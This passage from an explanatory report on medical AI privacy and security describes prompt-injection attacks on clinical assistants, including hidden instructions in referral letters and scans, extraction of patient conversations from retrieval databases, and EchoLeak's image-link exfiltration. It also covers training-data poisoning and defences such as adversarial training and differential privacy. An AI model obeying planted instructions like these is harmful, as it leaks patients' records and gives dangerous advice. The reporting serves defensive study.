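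A generator can also learn from text written about each scan. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that traces of de-identification (the removal of identifying details) in this text make a generator more likely to memorise the chest X-rays it was trained on. A step meant to protect patients may therefore make their images easier to reproduce. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) presents DeepSSIM++, a method for detecting copies in collections too large to check by eye.

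### Memory or medical knowledge?

Some newer models learn from coded health records instead of written notes. Each record is a sequence of diagnoses, drugs, test results and the time gaps between them, and the model learns to predict what comes next. A model might therefore predict correctly because it memorized one patient's record or because it learned how an illness usually develops.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) audited EHRMamba2. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a later version of the hospital database described in the previous section. They took part of a patient's record, removed any codes for a sensitive condition, and had the model generate many possible continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

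Given only a patient's age, the test flagged nobody for infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients for mental illness. About 72% of those flags were correct, but they identified only 11.4% of the patients with such a diagnosis. An attacker would already need a good part of the record, and would learn a probable diagnosis rather than whose record it was.

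Many of these predictions could be sound medical reasoning. The model predicted HIV for one flagged patient who had a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. The researchers were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, because the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. But heavy drinking also causes falls, so even this prediction may not come from a particular patient's record.

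To tell whether a prediction came from memorising one patient or from general knowledge, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and left the rest of the prompt alone. If the model had memorised the patient, this small change should make the prediction disappear. In the two cases they show, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests general knowledge. In a membership inference test on 10,000 samples, they also found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

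Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, then tested it on 300 of those patients who had depression and 300 patients with depression it had never trained on. For each patient, they gave the model just enough of the record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. In the best version of the model, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others, so being in the training data made no measurable difference.

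The model also predicted depression in 11% of continuations for training patients without that diagnosis. About 12% of all training patients had the diagnosis. If these rates held for everyone, an attacker who believed a prediction of depression would be right only about 17% of the time.

A comparison like this can still mislead if the two groups differ in some other way. If all the training records came from 2015 and all the others from 2022, a program could tell them apart by the drugs they mentioned and appear to detect membership, even if the model had memorised nothing. Shokri and colleagues avoided this by choosing both groups at random from the same set of records.

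In a further test, Stibbe and colleagues added one of two meaningless labels, chosen at random, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. Medical knowledge could not predict the label, so the model could recover it from the rest of the record only by having memorised it. The model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for other patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had memorised something about its training patients, but far too little to identify any one patient's label reliably.

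The same test gave a perfect score of 1.000 on a model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, and the reassuring result depends on how the developer trained the model and on how much data. The large model had 49.5 million parameters, which is fairly small by current standards, and Li and colleagues found that bigger language models memorised more.

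When a model is trained on patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data is enough to reveal their diagnosis. Such a model may have only a few hundred patients to learn from, which makes it easier to overfit.

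## Can hostile text make a medical assistant disclose records or give unsafe advice?

In tests, hostile text has made chatbots copy out other patients' conversations and put confidential records into a report. It has also led commercial models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. These tests used research datasets, synthetic records or invented patients, and none of the studies reports that a real hospital lost records this way. In 2025, however, security researchers found a flaw in a widely used AI office assistant that let an outsider extract private data by sending one email.

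Language models already summarise records, draft instructions for patients and help to check medication (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026, *MPIB*). Many of these systems look up guidelines or other documents before they answer, and an outsider might plant text for the model in any of those documents.

### Why a model can't keep data and instructions apart

When a doctor asks an assistant about a patient, the software joins the hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's question, the patient's file and any letters into one long sequence of tokens. The language model predicts an answer from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part starts, and developers train models to give the standing instructions priority. That training makes a model more likely to follow those instructions but doesn't guarantee it, because any sentence in the sequence can still influence the answer.

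Conventional software can keep data separate from commands. A programmer can pass a patient's surname to a database as a value, and the database won't run it as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data, so it can mistake data for instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health systems, describes prompt injection this way.

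Medical text makes the problem worse because it is full of legitimate instructions. Suppose a letter asks for a repeat blood test in six weeks. The assistant should only report that request if the doctor wants a summary, but should act on it if the doctor has said to book whatever the letter asks for. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a letter would resist injection but couldn't book the test.

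Models differ in how readily they follow hostile instructions. Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, asked eight commercial models to summarise a web page that contained one. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Saba followed it, while Claude 3, Kimi K2, Gemma and the smaller Llama 3 did not. The researchers kept only partial logs, so these results are a rough indication. None of the models had access to medical records.

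Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If an injection works once in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 300 letters has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Hostile text can come from the user, which is called direct injection, or from a third party who plants it in something the assistant will read later, which is called indirect injection. Users can also try what researchers call jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) notes that people share jailbreaking prompts on sites such as Reddit.

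Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get bad medical advice mostly endangers themselves, though they can also harm other people if the chatbot has access to those people's records. A patient can be endangered without having any choice in the matter if their doctor's AI assistant reads a letter containing a stranger's hostile instructions.

### From a referral letter to a leak

Suppose a hospital gives its cardiologists an assistant that reads referral letters, searches patients' files and drafts replies. A man who wants his former wife's psychiatric history sends the hospital a forged referral letter from her family doctor. Most of the letter describes chest pain, but it also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to include her psychiatric history in its reply.

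The cardiologist asks for a summary and a draft reply. The software puts her request, the letter and the patient's file into one sequence, and the model treats the hidden passage as part of the task. (This case is invented.)

The history could then leave the hospital in several ways:

- **A reply.** The assistant adds the history to the draft, and the cardiologist, who is busy, approves it. It goes to the address on the false letter.
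- **A link.** The assistant writes a web address that has the history encoded in it. If the cardiologist clicks on it, or if her screen loads it automatically as an image, the man's server receives the address and the history with it.
- **A tool.** If the assistant can send messages itself, it sends the history directly, and nobody checks it first.

Each route requires an assistant that has access to private data, reads text from an untrusted source, and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

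Removing any one condition stops the leak. If the assistant could search only cardiology notes, it would have no psychiatric history to disclose. If it read only text written by hospital staff, the man would need an accomplice inside the hospital. If its only output were plain text shown to the cardiologist, she would see a history that she may be allowed to see anyway, and the man would receive nothing. But referral letters come from outside and replies have to go back out, so removing any of these conditions would make the assistant less useful to the hospital.

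An attacker could cause unsafe advice without getting any data out of the hospital, so blocking every outgoing link would not prevent it. If the letter falsely stated that the patient tolerates penicillin, the assistant might repeat this in its summary, and a doctor might act on it.

The assistant adds new risks, but the older ones remain. The man in the example might find it easier to steal a nurse's password than to trick the assistant. The review *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) concentrates on the steps in which the system retrieves documents and writes an answer. It treats data storage and transmission as familiar problems of health care IT.

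### Patients' conversations copied from a database

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to connect a chatbot to documents it wasn't trained on. The system converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the nearest documents:

retrieved documents = the *k* documents *d* with the smallest distance between *e*(*q*) and *e*(*d*)

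Here *q* is the question and *e* is the function that produces the embeddings. Suppose a question about diabetes has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a conversation about insulin has (0.8, 0.2) and one about a broken wrist has (0.1, 0.9). The question is about 0.14 from the insulin conversation and 1.13 from the wrist conversation, so the system retrieves the insulin conversation. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. The model then receives the retrieved text and the question together.

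Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested whether a user could make a chatbot copy out text it had retrieved from a database. They built the database from 200,000 doctor-patient conversations in a research dataset, and the chatbot retrieved two for each question. The attacker could only send questions and read the answers.

Each hostile question had one part that steered the search towards a topic and another that asked for the retrieved text. Without the second part, the model copied little. If the second part was very long, it dominated the embedding, so different questions retrieved the same few documents.

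The table shows the results of 250 questions of each kind. An answer counts as copied if it contains at least 20 consecutive tokens from the database.

| Model | Copied answers, random topics | Copied answers, chosen diseases | Conversations about the chosen disease extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 107 | 118 | 89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96 | 54 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 115 | 183 | 148 |

The random topics came from ordinary web text, so an attacker who knew nothing about the database could get copied text from about four in ten questions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly three-quarters of the questions about chosen diseases produced copied text. Retrieving up to four documents per question instead of two didn't make the leak much worse, because the models tended to copy from only one of them.

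Unlike the Yale hospital notes, these conversations were not memorised training data. Zeng and colleagues also found that adding retrieved text made models less likely to reproduce their own training data.

The attacker here was an ordinary user, and the victims were other patients. The attack worked because the system let every user search everyone's conversations. If patients could search only their own files, the same question would return nothing they weren't entitled to see. The attacker also asked about a disease rather than a particular person. To learn a neighbour's history, they would need to know a detail that singled out the neighbour's conversation, and to recognise that conversation when it appeared.

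All three models are now old, but the weakness doesn't depend much on their age, because a good assistant should be able to repeat a document on request. A newer model might refuse more often, but the software would still have given it the wrong person's file.

### An assistant that wrote medical reports

More recently, Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked an assistant that had tools and a patient database. The application writes reports on hospital visits, including visits for suspected Covid-19. The patient records were synthetic, but the X-rays came from a public research collection. In May and June 2026, Kearns tested five small, inexpensive models: three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

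Hostile text could enter by three routes, and Kearns ran 20 attacks per route on each model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the application's original design.

| Who plants the text | Where it goes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in user | The request that the user's browser sends to the server | 59% |
| Someone who can write in the patient's record | A free-text field, such as a clinical note | 42% |
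| Someone who can write in the reference library | The description of an X-ray that the assistant looks up | 31% |

The first route depended largely on an ordinary programming mistake, of a kind found in web applications long before language models existed. The application assembled the model's instructions on the user's side, where the user could edit them. One attack changed the number of a hospital visit, and it worked on almost every model. The application also kept one conversation open for all its users, so hostile text in one person's request could bring up a report on another patient.

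Of the attacks through patients' records and the X-ray library, 70 tried to extract confidential information. Nine (13%) succeeded, and seven of those disclosed patient records. Another 80 tried to change the Covid-19 diagnosis or its stated probability, and 47 (about 59%) succeeded.

Kearns then rebuilt the application with tighter permissions and other controls. After that, no attack disclosed a patient record, but 32 of the 80 attacks on the diagnosis still worked. Two of them, written to look like a physician's notes, succeeded against every model in both designs. The report writer was supposed to use physicians' notes, so the request did not look unusual. A doctor might not notice the attack either, because the finished report would look normal.

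Two attacks on the application also tested the link route from the invented case by asking for a report containing an image address with patient data inside it. No model included the address when the text came from the X-ray library, but three of the five did when a logged-in user altered the request. The data would leak only if a program then opened the address.

Kearns ran each attack only once per model, judged the results alone, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two goals is large. The gap also fits the three conditions, since an attack on the diagnosis doesn't need a way to send data out.

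### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. The primary account is by Ravia (2025) of Aim Labs, the security team that found it.

The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything in it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and follow the instructions. It then put confidential data into the address of an image, and the image loaded automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

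According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, the attack evaded a filter designed to recognise prompt injection and another that removed suspicious links. Microsoft also restricted which sites could supply images, but the attackers found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch the address for them.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. No one was known to have used the flaw to steal data.

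The finding matters for hospitals because it involved a finished product from a large company, and the attacker needed only an email address. All three conditions were present, and the defences around them failed. A hospital that used Copilot for office work might have had patients' details in staff emails, and the attack could have reached them before the fix. Ravia also thinks the technique may work against other chatbots that retrieve documents, and Willison describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

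An assistant built into a medical records system may or may not have the same flaw, depending on whether it reads text from outsiders and whether its screen can load an image from another site. The researchers targeted company data, and the published accounts don't describe a test on medical records. Hospitals would have to test their own assistants to find out.

### Unsafe advice from an altered question

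*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In some of the 12 scenarios, the hostile text promoted red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes or cancer. In others, it promoted the opioid oxycodone for a cough, or thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy.

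Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, and at the third turn a program added hostile text to the patient's request for treatment. For the milder recommendations, the text used details of the patient's case to make the product sound suitable, while for most of the dangerous ones it cited invented research or guidelines. The researchers checked whether the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn and whether it maintained that recommendation at the sixth.

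The researchers ran each scenario three times per model, which gave 108 conversations with hostile text and 108 without. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the conversations with hostile text (94.4%) and four of those without it (3.7%). In 75 of the 108 conversations with hostile text, they still made it at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The paper's headline rate for the most dangerous recommendations is 91.7%, but two groups of results appear to be swapped, judging by its list of scenarios. The correct figure seems to be slightly higher, at 42 of 45, or 93.3%.

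The team also ran a short test on the leading models of October 2025, using only the thalidomide scenario. This time, code in the patient's browser added the hostile text to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None did so without the hostile text. Five attempts per model are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that a larger model wasn't automatically safe.

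In these tests, the patient is the victim, and somebody else alters the message on its way to the model. The researchers suggest that a malicious browser extension could do this. This attack is realistic, but it assumes that the attacker already controls what the browser sends. An extension with that much power could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen without deceiving the model. The results are more worrying for text that reaches the model by an easier route, such as a web page or a document, but this study didn't test those routes.

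No doctor took part in the conversations. A pharmacist or doctor would probably stop a prescription for thalidomide in pregnancy because the danger is well known. But a patient could buy red ginseng without anyone's approval, and one who took it for bleeding or cancer might delay proper treatment.

### Does it matter where the hostile text comes from?

The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (MPIB) study compared hostile text in the user's question with hostile text in a retrieved document, such as a false update to a guideline. Lee, Jang and Choi tested 13 models with public parameters, including general models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families and several trained further on medical text. They didn't test GPT, Claude or Gemini.

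This test scores each answer from 0 to 4 by how much harm it could do to a patient, while most security tests count an attack as successful if the model obeys. A score of 2 means moderate harm, and 3 or 4 means severe harm. The table gives the results for six of the models without added defences, as percentages of attacks.

| Model | Severe harm, text in the question | Severe harm, text in a document | Moderate or severe harm, text in a document |
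|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.7 | 1.6 | 59.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6 | 37.5 | 59.4 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 67.2 | 26.6 | 56.2 |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 94.0 | 53.1 | 81.2 |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B (medical) | 94.0 | 64.1 | 92.2 |

Hostile documents caused severe harm less often than hostile questions did in every model. They still affected many answers, but the harm was more often in how the answer framed or cited the evidence than in a dangerous dose or treatment. Measuring only whether the models obeyed the hostile text would have missed this difference. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, gave a harmful answer to most of the hostile documents, but only one in 64 of its answers was severely harmful.

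The medically trained models, Meditron and MMed-Llama, did worse than most of the general ones. The medical training may not be the cause, because they may have started from weaker models.

Only 1,226 of the benchmark's 9,697 items are attacks. The rest are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse too often. The researchers also set most items aside for developing defences. The published totals imply that each model's rates are based on 67 hostile questions and 64 hostile documents.

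Another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the answers. It gave an unusable score in 27.2% of cases, and the researchers counted all of these as harmful, to be cautious. The harm rates for hostile documents are too low to include more than about half of these answers, so the rest must be counted in the rates for hostile questions, which are probably too high. Two doctors who scored 300 answers agreed on severe harm 97.3% of the time, which shows that people can apply the scale consistently but not that the scoring model did.

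A hostile question usually comes from the user, unless someone has altered it on the way, as in the *JAMA Network Open* study, whereas a hostile document comes from a third party and could affect every patient whose question retrieves it. In every benchmark test, the system has already retrieved the hostile document. A real attacker would first have to get the document into the hospital's library and make it rank high enough for the search to find it, so the overall chance of harm would be lower than these percentages.

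### Instructions hidden in scans

Putting written instructions in an image doesn't require a computer search, unlike the faint pixel changes described earlier in this report. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) wrote text on medical images instructing the model to describe the organ as healthy.

One study tested 594 attacks on four models, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides. The hostile instruction appeared in the text that accompanied the image, in the image itself, or in an image shown just before it. The writing in the images was sometimes large and clear, sometimes tiny, and sometimes almost the same colour as the background, so that a person could easily miss it.

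The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Without hostile text | With hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Tiny or faint writing worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint writing worked much less well on the two Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it. Putting the instruction in the preceding image was less effective overall.

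The attacker in this case would usually be a third party. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc, and send them to the company that runs the model. Someone with access at any of these points could add a line of text to a scan without knowing the model's parameters. The text doesn't cover the tumour, so a radiologist would still see it, but a system that used the model to decide which scans a radiologist should see first could put that patient at the back of the queue.

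The results without an attack, in the left-hand column, are already a reason not to use these models for diagnosis. The researchers chose obvious cancers, and the models still missed between a sixth and two-fifths of them. The study also included no healthy patients, so a model that reported cancer in every image would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how well the models could tell patients with cancer from healthy ones.

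### Falsehoods planted in training text

An attacker can also poison a model by publishing false medical text where developers will collect it for training. A filter that checks conversations for hostile text would miss this attack because the false text is in the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

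That share is one token in 100,000. In a training set of 10 billion tokens, it would be 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. An attacker could generate that much text with a chatbot in an afternoon, but would also have to get it into the developer's training data, whereas the researchers added it themselves. Developers also filter their data and train models further afterwards, which could weaken the effect. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of text can be enough, but it doesn't measure how often an outsider would succeed.

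An attacker can also tamper with a model after it has been trained. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, describes an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT. Its creators edited GPT-J, an openly available language model, to give false information about chosen subjects. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for downloading models, to show how a user might install it without knowing it had been altered. A hospital that runs a free model on its own computers to keep its data private would need to check where the model came from.

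Poisoning a model doesn't target a particular person, and could mislead anyone who asks about the affected subject in every hospital that uses the model. By comparison, a hostile referral letter affects one patient, and a false guideline affects those whose questions retrieve it.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. The oncology team tested models from 2024, and the MPIB models are about as old. Kearns's tests are the most recent, but they covered only small models. The newest evidence here on large commercial models is the set of 15 thalidomide conversations from October 2025. None of these studies repeated its attacks on later flagship models.

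Newer models may well resist cruder attacks, such as text that openly tells the model to ignore its instructions. Kearns found that false clinical notes were harder to stop. There is less reason to expect a better model to solve that problem, because even a careful doctor would usually trust a colleague's note in a patient's file. To reject a false note, the model would need evidence that it was false, such as a contradictory test result or a record of who wrote it.

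## What can protect medical AI, and what does each protection cost?

The most dependable protections for medical AI keep something the attacker needs out of reach. A digital signature shows whether someone altered a scan after it left the scanner, and a chatbot can't leak a record it never received. Protections built into the model are less reliable and often make it less accurate. Training a classifier to withstand altered images, one such protection, can also make it easier to work out whose images it learned from.

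### Training on altered images

A medical classifier can go through the same kind of adversarial training as a signal controller. At each step, the computer finds the small change to an image that most misleads the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the answer stays the same. A common version minimises:

loss on the original image + *β* × (difference between the answers for the original and altered images)

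A larger *β* puts more weight on steady answers and less on correct ones.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy on five collections of small medical images. They limited each change to 4/255 of the brightness scale, or about 1.6%. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. This is the average of the success rates for each diagnosis, so common diagnoses don't dominate.

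| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.55 | 76.08 |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| Tissue slides, blurred or otherwise degraded | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| Retinal scans, blurred or otherwise degraded | 27.72 | 60.90 |
| All five collections, under attack | At most 0.04 | 57 to 74 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images because it makes a model rely less on faint patterns that people can't see. Ordinary models rely partly on these patterns, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. To show that the patterns are useful, Mouton and colleagues altered each training image until an ordinary model mistook it for a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. To a specialist, the images would look normal but wrongly labelled. A new model trained only on these images still scored 59.24%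 on real tissue slides, compared with about 11% for guessing. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added, so those patterns also carry information about ordinary slides.

Adversarial training is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. For retinal scans, it results in about 10 fewer correct answers per 100 unaltered images. If it results in 57 to 74 more correct answers per 100 attacked images, it breaks even only when attackers alter 12% to 15% of all scans. No attack of this kind has been confirmed on a working diagnostic system, so a hospital would probably lose more correct diagnoses than it gained. The training might still be worthwhile for an insurer that pays claims based on submitted photographs.

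Poor image quality may be a better reason to use adversarial training, which more than doubled accuracy on degraded retinal scans that no one had attacked. It didn't help with degraded chest X-rays of pneumonia. The researchers didn't train the ordinary models on degraded images, which could have closed some of the gap. They also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the drawbacks could be different for full-size scans.

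Other defences try to detect altered images or filter out the changes before classification. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) warns that these methods offer no guarantees when they miss a change.

### What a certificate of robustness covers

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks used in training, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated bound can alter the model's answer for a particular image.

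The two-measurement classifier from the first section shows how such a proof works. The patient's score was 0.2, and changing each measurement by up to *e* moves the score by at most 3*e*. If *e* is 0.05, the score can't fall below 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the classifier will report disease whatever the attacker does. If *e* is 0.1, the score could fall to −0.1, so no certificate is possible.

Certified methods have to estimate the worst case through a neural network's many layers, and the estimate tends to become too pessimistic. Song and colleagues tested three of these methods on the Yale face images. The best gave correct, certified answers for 68.87% of new images, and the other two for only 36.77% and 18.09%. The best method's accuracy on unaltered images was 92.80%, compared with 98.25% for an ordinary model. None of the three could handle the large network that the team used for the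 CIFAR10 photographs, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, and a full-size medical scan would be far harder.

A certificate also says nothing about changes larger than the bound. It offers no protection against a visible patch or a forged tumour.

### Signing the scan

A digital signature can reveal both faint noise and forged tumours. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the image file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Before anyone uses the scan, the hospital's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. If someone has changed even one pixel, the check fails. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures.

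Signing doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but the hospital has to manage the keys, and older scanners may not be able to sign. Legitimate changes, such as compressing a scan or removing the patient's name, also break the signature. The software that makes the change must then sign the new version, and its key becomes another target for attackers.

Like a connected car's certificate, a signature doesn't prove that the data is true, so it can't expose an image that an attacker falsified before signing. A dishonest dermatologist could put a patch on the camera's lens, and the camera would sign the photograph as usual.

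### How robust training can expose its training data

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer for every slightly altered version of a training image. The model is less consistent on new images, and Song and colleagues showed in the privacy paper behind the Princeton article that this difference helps an attacker with membership inference, which means working out whether an image was used in training. One adversarially trained CIFAR10 model correctly classified 96% of its training images under attack, but only 47% of new ones. If the model stays confident when an attacker slightly alters an image, that image was therefore probably in the training data.

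Song and colleagues also removed individual images from the training data, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence in the removed images changed. The change was larger for the robust model, which means it depended more on each training example.

They tested six robust training methods, three of them certified, and reported the attacker's advantage over guessing:

advantage = 2 × (attack accuracy − 50%)

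The table compares ordinary models with the robust model that leaked most on each dataset.

| Data | Advantage, ordinary model | Advantage, robust model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Yale) | 11.70% | 52.10% | 4.5 times |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 14.24% | 28.98% | 2.0 times |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 14.86% | 51.34% | 3.5 times |
| Movements recorded by a phone | 10.72% | 20.26% | 1.9 times |

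The reported increase of up to 4.5 times is therefore correct, but it comes from one certified method on one set of faces, where the attack's accuracy rose from 55.85% to 76.05%. Even with the robust model, few of the people the attack flagged would be members. In the earlier example of 10 members among 1,000 candidates, members would make up about 1.3% of the people flagged with the ordinary model and 3.1% with the robust one, assuming the attack is equally accurate for members and non-members.

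The leak grew with the amount of robust training. On CIFAR10, attack accuracy was 57% when the model trained only on unaltered images. It rose to 67% when half of the training images were altered, 72% with three-quarters and 76% with all of them. Training against larger changes also increased the leak.

The certified methods did not increase the leak on Fashion-MNIST. Attack accuracy was at most 53%, compared with 57% for the ordinary model, but this may be because the certified models fitted even their training images poorly. In a separate test, the team trained a certified model on only a fifth of CIFAR10, which it could fit well, and attack accuracy rose from 71.50% to as much as 78.50%.

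Song and colleagues tried two remedies. One makes the model's stated confidence less extreme without changing its answers. The other trains the model to treat original and altered images more alike. On Fashion-MNIST, this second remedy reduced attack accuracy from 64.49% to 51.49%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 90.88% to 86.98%. They left open whether robustness and privacy must always conflict.

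### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, argued that training a model to resist adversarial attacks need not make it easier to tell whose data it was trained on. He measured this risk by the gap between the model's average loss on new examples and its average loss on training examples. In a simple mathematical setting, he proved that adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap, depending on the size of the adversarial changes and the number of training examples. He found the same in experiments on photographs. A hospital therefore can't know whether a robust model leaks more than an ordinary one without testing it.

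Developers can also combine robust training with differential privacy, the mathematical limit on leakage explained below. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) found that the combination made membership inference less accurate on CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains why the two are hard to combine. Private training tends to make a model easier to fool, and the altered copies of each example used in robust training take more time and memory and complicate the privacy calculation. *DeMem* (2024) uses a different method that reportedly improves the privacy of robust models on photographs while preserving their robustness.

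Newer research has found a similar conflict for reconstruction attacks. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied face-recognition models and several defences against reconstruction. Three of them protected the faces only to the extent that they made the models easier to fool. The researchers then deliberately reversed adversarial training, which cut the share of faces an attacker could reconstruct from 84% to 6.5% but left the model more exposed to altered images.

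They trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise every image, and reconstruction still failed. They conclude that robust models expose faces because the models rely on features people can see, such as the shape of a face, while patterns invisible to people produce no recognisable picture. Song and colleagues gave a different explanation for membership inference.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested models trained in 13 different ways. Some recent defences had seemed to protect faces from reconstruction without making the model easier to fool. That advantage shrank once the attacker adapted the attack to the defence. Against one defence, the share of faces reconstructed rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

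This conflict probably matters less for diagnosis, because an image reconstructed from a diagnostic model might not match any one patient. Membership inference can identify whether a specific patient's data was used in training, so the 2019 result is more relevant to hospitals, although the size of the effect on real scans is unknown.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one patient's data can change the trained model, whatever attack someone later invents. Let *D* and *D*′ be training sets that differ in one patient's record, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models:

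P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + *δ*

Here exp(*ε*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *ε* (epsilon), and *δ* (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy, because training would produce much the same model with or without the patient's data.

Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a patient was in the training data. If *ε* is 1 and we ignore *δ*, even a perfect attack can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. If *ε* is 8, the upper limit is 96.8%, so the guarantee rules out very little. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits.

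The guarantee doesn't cover inferences from general medical knowledge, such as the genetic marker inferred from a warfarin dose.

The usual training method has two extra steps, clipping and noise. The computer calculates each patient's gradient separately and shrinks any that exceed a set length. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise and updates the model.

The earlier example in this report, in which a server recovered a patient's measurements from an update, shows why both clipping and noise are necessary. The gradients were −0.27, −0.225 and −0.45, with a length of about 0.57. Clipping them to a length of 0.3 gives −0.142, −0.118 and −0.236. Dividing the first two by the third still reveals the measurements, 0.6 and 0.5, because clipping shrinks all three equally. If the computer then adds noise of, for example, 0.20, −0.15 and 0.10, the same division gives −0.43 and 1.97, which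 are useless to the attacker. Clipping is still needed because it limits each patient's contribution to the set length, so a fixed amount of noise is enough.

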